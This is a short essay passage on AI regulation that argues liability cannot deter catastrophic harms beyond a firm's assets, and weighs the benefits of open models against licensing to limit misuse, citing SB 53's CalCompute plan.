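Liability works better for present harms than for the largest disasters. A company that may have to compensate people it injures has a reason to test its products first, and that testing might also catch behaviour that would be dangerous in a stronger system. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 2 per cent, so the firm has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Lawmakers who want to prevent the largest disasters therefore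 need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

The two aims conflict most over open models. Universities can download and examine an open model without the company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a technology firm. A government that feared misuse or loss of control might allow only a few licensed companies to build or release powerful models, because a few companies are easier to watch and stop. Lazar and colleagues object that the industry leaders who signed the Statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". People who fear extinction should worry about this too, since a government may find it hard to shut down a system whose owner it depends on.

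Lawmakers can reduce this conflict but not remove it. They could restrict only models that fail specific tests for dangerous abilities and leave weaker ones open. They could also pay for computers that universities and small firms can use. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, but building it depends on state funding.
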